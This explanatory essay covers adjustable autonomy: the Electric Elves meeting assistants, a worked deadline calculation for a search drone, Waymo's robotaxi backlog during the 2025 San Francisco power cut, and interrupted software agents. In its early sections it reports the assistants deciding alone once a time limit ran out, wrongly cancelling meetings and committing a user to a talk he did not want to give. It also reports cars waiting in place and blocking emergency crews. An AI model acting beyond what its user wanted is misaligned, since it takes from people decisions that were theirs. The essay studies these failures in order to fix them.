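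*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes the first version. Each assistant learned two sets of rules from its user's past answers, one for what to decide and one for when to leave the decision to the user. If it left a decision to the user, it waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues gathered in a meeting room while an assistant waited for its user to say whether he or she was coming.

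The team then added a time limit. If the user did not answer within five minutes, the assistant decided alone. This worked better at first, but it led to new failures when the assistants ran around the clock.

| Failure | What the later version did |
|---|---|
| An assistant wrongly cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director | Counted the high cost of a wrong cancellation, and asked first |
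| The time limit ran out, and an assistant wrongly cancelled the group's weekly meeting | Delayed the meeting to give the user more time to answer |
| An assistant delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | Chose one longer delay |
| The time limit ran out, and an assistant volunteered Tambe for a talk he did not want to give | Allowed more time when its own judgment was poor |

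The assistant's five-minute limit for a reply was reasonable for some requests but too short for others. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their office computer, an hour to answer one on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. If replies arrive at a constant rate, 63 percent of office users would answer within the limit, but only 8 percent of handheld users would. For the other 92 percent, the assistant would make the decision itself, even though it had asked because it was unsure.

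### Planning for no reply

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a transfer-of-control strategy, where "control" means the right to make one particular decision. The strategy is an ordered plan for whom to ask, how long to wait, when to gain time and when to act alone. They write H for asking the human, A for the agent deciding, and D for changing the team's arrangements to gain time, such as by delaying a meeting. Under the old time limit, written H(5)A, the agent asked the human, waited five minutes and then decided. Under HDHA, it asks, delays the meeting, asks again and then decides.

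Choosing a plan takes four estimates:

- how good each party's decision is likely to be;
- how likely each party is to answer by a given time;
- how much waiting costs the team;
- what it costs to buy time, and how much time that buys.

The later assistants made these choices with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of actions with uncertain results. For each meeting, the software worked out the best next step in about 2,800 situations, which differed in details such as the time left and the user's location. An assistant could therefore change its plan when its user left the office.

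The researchers also calculated how simple plans would score when the user had an active part in a small meeting. Higher scores are better.

| Where the user is | Act alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act alone | Ask, delay, then act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |

The enormous penalty in the second row comes from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so the ranking matters more than the figure. Asking and then acting alone beats both acting at once and waiting indefinitely. Delaying the meeting barely helps if the user is in the office, and makes things worse if they are away. Scerri and colleagues explain that extra time is most valuable when the chance of a reply is moderate, because someone who answers quickly doesn't need it and someone who is unlikely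 to answer at all won't use it.

The new assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months, and most users had about half of their meetings moved or cancelled. The assistants usually made at least half of these changes on their own. They never repeated the first version's serious mistakes, and their errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too early. People sent far fewer emails about late arrivals. Some also began arriving a minute or two early so that their assistant wouldn't decide they were late and delay the meeting.

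This is good evidence that the plans fixed the failures that prompted them, but weaker evidence about other workplaces, because the users included the researchers who built the system, and nobody ran the old and new versions side by side. The software also treated any answer a user gave as correct.

Users could overrule the calculation in advance. Some banned their assistants from moving meetings to lunchtime. Others banned them from deciding alone in certain situations, such as when the user was in the office at the time of the meeting and knew they would answer. Such a ban determines how the assistant must treat that user's silence, so nobody has to estimate a probability.

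### How long to wait

The same reasoning gives the search drone a deadline. Suppose it reaches a fork between two gullies as cloud closes in, and has time to search only one. The operator knows the hiker's habits, so the operator's choice is worth 1.0 and the drone's 0.7. Replies arrive at a constant average rate of one per 30 seconds. Waiting t seconds reduces the value of either choice by 0.0005t², because the cloud thickens faster as time passes.

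If the drone asks, waits until time T and then chooses for itself, the expected value is:

∫ P(t) × [1.0 − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [0.7 − W(T)]

The integral runs from 0 to T, P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and W(t) is the cost of waiting. The first part covers the cases where the operator answers in time, and the second covers the rest.

The best T follows from comparing one more second of waiting with what it costs. The chance of a reply in the next second is about 1/30, and a reply improves the decision by 0.3, so the expected gain is 0.3/30 = 0.01. The waiting cost is rising at 0.001t per second. Waiting pays until the two are equal:

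0.001t = 0.01, so t = 10 seconds

Choosing at once is worth 0.70. Waiting up to 10 seconds for the operator to answer raises this to about 0.745, but waiting up to 30 seconds lowers it to 0.65, and waiting indefinitely lowers it to 0.10. Even with the best deadline, the operator answers in time in only 28 percent of cases. The drone will usually have to choose for itself, so its own choice needs to be acceptable.

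| What changes | Gain from one more second | Rise in waiting cost per second | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.001t | 10 s |
| The operator takes 60 seconds on average | 0.005 | 0.001t | 5 s |
| The drone's choice is worth 0.9 | 0.0033 | 0.001t | 3.3 s |
| The drone waits in clearer air, where waiting costs 0.0001t² | 0.01 | 0.0002t | 50 s |

The deadline comes earlier for a slower operator, though this may seem unfair to someone who needs time to think, because each second of waiting is less likely to produce an answer and is just as risky. If the operator needs longer, the designer should make waiting safer, which in this example extends the deadline far more than anything else.

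If the penalty for waiting rises steadily instead of accelerating, there may be no deadline. At 0.002 per second, another second of waiting is always worth it, so the drone should leave the choice to the operator indefinitely, though a real drone's battery would eventually end the wait. At 0.02 per second, the drone should never ask. Scerri and colleagues prove a general version of the first result.

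The constant reply rate is the least realistic assumption. It implies that an operator who has been silent for a minute is as likely to answer in the next second as one who has just received the request. In practice, a long silence suggests that nobody is there. If there is only an even chance that the operator is at the tablet, and an absent operator never answers, the drone's estimate of the chance of a reply falls with each second of silence, so its deadline is just under five seconds instead of 10.

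The drone can also gain time. Suppose that after 10 seconds it could climb out of the cloud, which would return the loss from waiting to its starting rate. It would then be back in its original position, worth 0.745, instead of having to decide for itself, worth 0.70. The climb is worthwhile if its penalty is less than 0.045. But by the same calculation, another climb would be worthwhile 10 seconds later, and another after that, much like the assistant that kept delaying a meeting. The later Elves avoided this because each further delay carried a larger penalty and the software ruled out a fourth.

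### Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

All these calculations involve one machine and one decision. Scerri and colleagues warned that a person given many decisions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. This happened on a large scale to the robotaxi company Waymo on December 20, 2025.

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally send requests to remote staff to confirm that this is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in place and added to the traffic jams.

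The cars overwhelmed the staff gradually. The Voice of San Francisco reports that, according to Waymo's product director, the early part of the power cut caused few problems. Requests built up as the power cut lasted into the evening and the cars met more and more dark signals.

A queue for remote operators can grow quickly. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. The request rates and answer time used here are invented. If all 70 operators were free to help San Francisco and each question took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, cars would get prompt answers. At 200, the queue would grow by 60 cars every minute. After five minutes, 300 cars would be waiting, and a new request would take more than two minutes to reach the front.

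A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same problem at the same time. Staffing based on an average day may then be inadequate, because it assumes that cars get into difficulty independently. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing by the city's transport agency, gives the best account of the scale:

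- Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.
- They stopped for more than two minutes 1,593 times, and in 96 percent of cases eventually drove on by themselves.
- The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday.
- A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed fire crews.

Emergency dispatchers trying to get the cars moved could not get an answer either. They called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo said the surge in requests from cars had also delayed the hotline. There had been a warning six months earlier, when dispatchers called five times and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

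The mayor also texted Waymo's chief executive during the power cut. She replied to his first messages about blocked streets with a thumbs-up emoji, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). The emoji showed that the messages had arrived, but it could have meant "I have read this", "we are dealing with it" or "it is done". At 8:24 p.m. she wrote that her teams had cleared the locations before seven and had said they would tell him.

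A Waymo spokesperson attributed some of the delays to the power cut's effect on local connectivity, according to a news report reposted by LightSource. The case therefore does not isolate the effect of busy staff, although Waymo emphasized the number of requests in its later explanations.

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle researcher, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. I agree that the company should have been ready for a surge, but the cars' design made the surge worse. The cars kept sending requests when answers were slow, and many waited where waiting did the most harm. In the gully example, if the average reply took five minutes instead of 30 seconds, the deadline would fall from 10 seconds to one, so there would be little point in sending a request.

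If nobody answers by the deadline, a car cannot simply drive on, because a wrong decision at a junction could kill someone. But it can wait somewhere safer. A car that pulls over before the junction can wait several minutes without blocking an ambulance. Waymo told its cars to pull over when it suspended service at about 5:55 p.m., but the city received most reports of obstructions between 6 and 8 p.m. The instruction would have been more useful if each car's plan had included it from the start, so that the cars could pull over before traffic filled the space at the kerb.

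### What Waymo changed

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment and was adapting them to a larger fleet. It began sending cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had revised its response to power cuts and improved its ability to add staff during major incidents, but its representative could not say how many extra people it had hired, according to KQED.

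Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the federal government should require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would help in any kind of emergency, even an unforeseen one, but a company would need a great many to answer every car in a city at once. Telling the whole fleet about the power cut is a better remedy for this problem, because it answers hundreds of identical questions together and leaves staff free for the unusual ones.

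*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported on November 18, 2026, that several cars had caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. Five days later, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the company would suspend rides before another storm arrived. Suspending rides is a blunt solution, but a car in a depot does not need to ask a person for help. It works only when the company knows what the cars will face, so it would not help in an earthquake, which comes without a forecast.

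Regulators have begun to limit how long companies can take to answer. From July 2026, a California law requires operators of driverless cars to have a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. After Waymo cars contributed to gridlock on the Fourth of July, San Francisco's mayor asked for statewide standards for emergencies and major events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). The 30-second rule will do the most good if regulators test it during a surge in calls, since an average over quiet days would hide slow answers during the surge.

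### Software agents and unfinished actions

An AI agent that books travel or edits files can also be left waiting for its user. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* recommends the strategies developed for the Elves as a starting point for such agents. It gives an example that would be familiar to users of the Elves, in which a personal assistant may be right to move a routine appointment by itself but wrong to cancel an important meeting.

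Asking for approval every time is an unsafe default. The report warns that repeated requests burden people, and that passing a decision to someone is ineffective if they lack the time, context or expertise to make it. A user who has approved 30 harmless steps may approve the next without reading it, in which case the agent learns little more from the approval than it would from no reply.

Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and distinguished two ways for a user to step in. An interruption pauses or stops the agent, while a takeover lets the user work directly in the same browser or document, or carry out a step of the agent's plan. Some systems also have a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as a bank's. But Feng and colleagues caution that the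 user may be distracted. An agent in watch mode should therefore still ask for an explicit yes before it sends money.

Stopping an agent does not settle what happens to actions it has already begun. Feng and colleagues list several possibilities: abort at once, finish the current step, or undo what the agent has done. The best choice depends on how far each action has got. Suppose an agent is organizing a conference trip when its user takes over:

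| State of the action | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | Invitations are waiting to go out | Hold them and show them to the user |
| Under way and safe to stop | The agent is comparing hotels | Stop and keep its notes |
| Under way and harmful to leave half done | The agent has submitted a payment but has no receipt | Find out whether the payment went through before doing anything else |
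| Finished and reversible | The trip is in the calendar | Leave it there and offer to remove it |
| Finished and irreversible | The agent has emailed a client | Tell the user immediately |

The payment is the most dangerous of these. If the user sees no booking and reserves a room while the agent's payment is still going through, they will have two rooms. The agent should show the payment as pending and warn the user not to repeat it. Aborting the payment immediately would not help, because the hotel may already have the money.

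The user also needs to know what the agent has promised. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* recommends that systems record responsibilities and outstanding commitments as well as the progress of the work. If the agent has told a colleague that it will confirm the travel dates by Friday, the user takes on that promise and may break it unless the agent mentions it. When the user returns the task, the agent should check the bookings again before continuing, because its record doesn't cover the time when the user was in charge.
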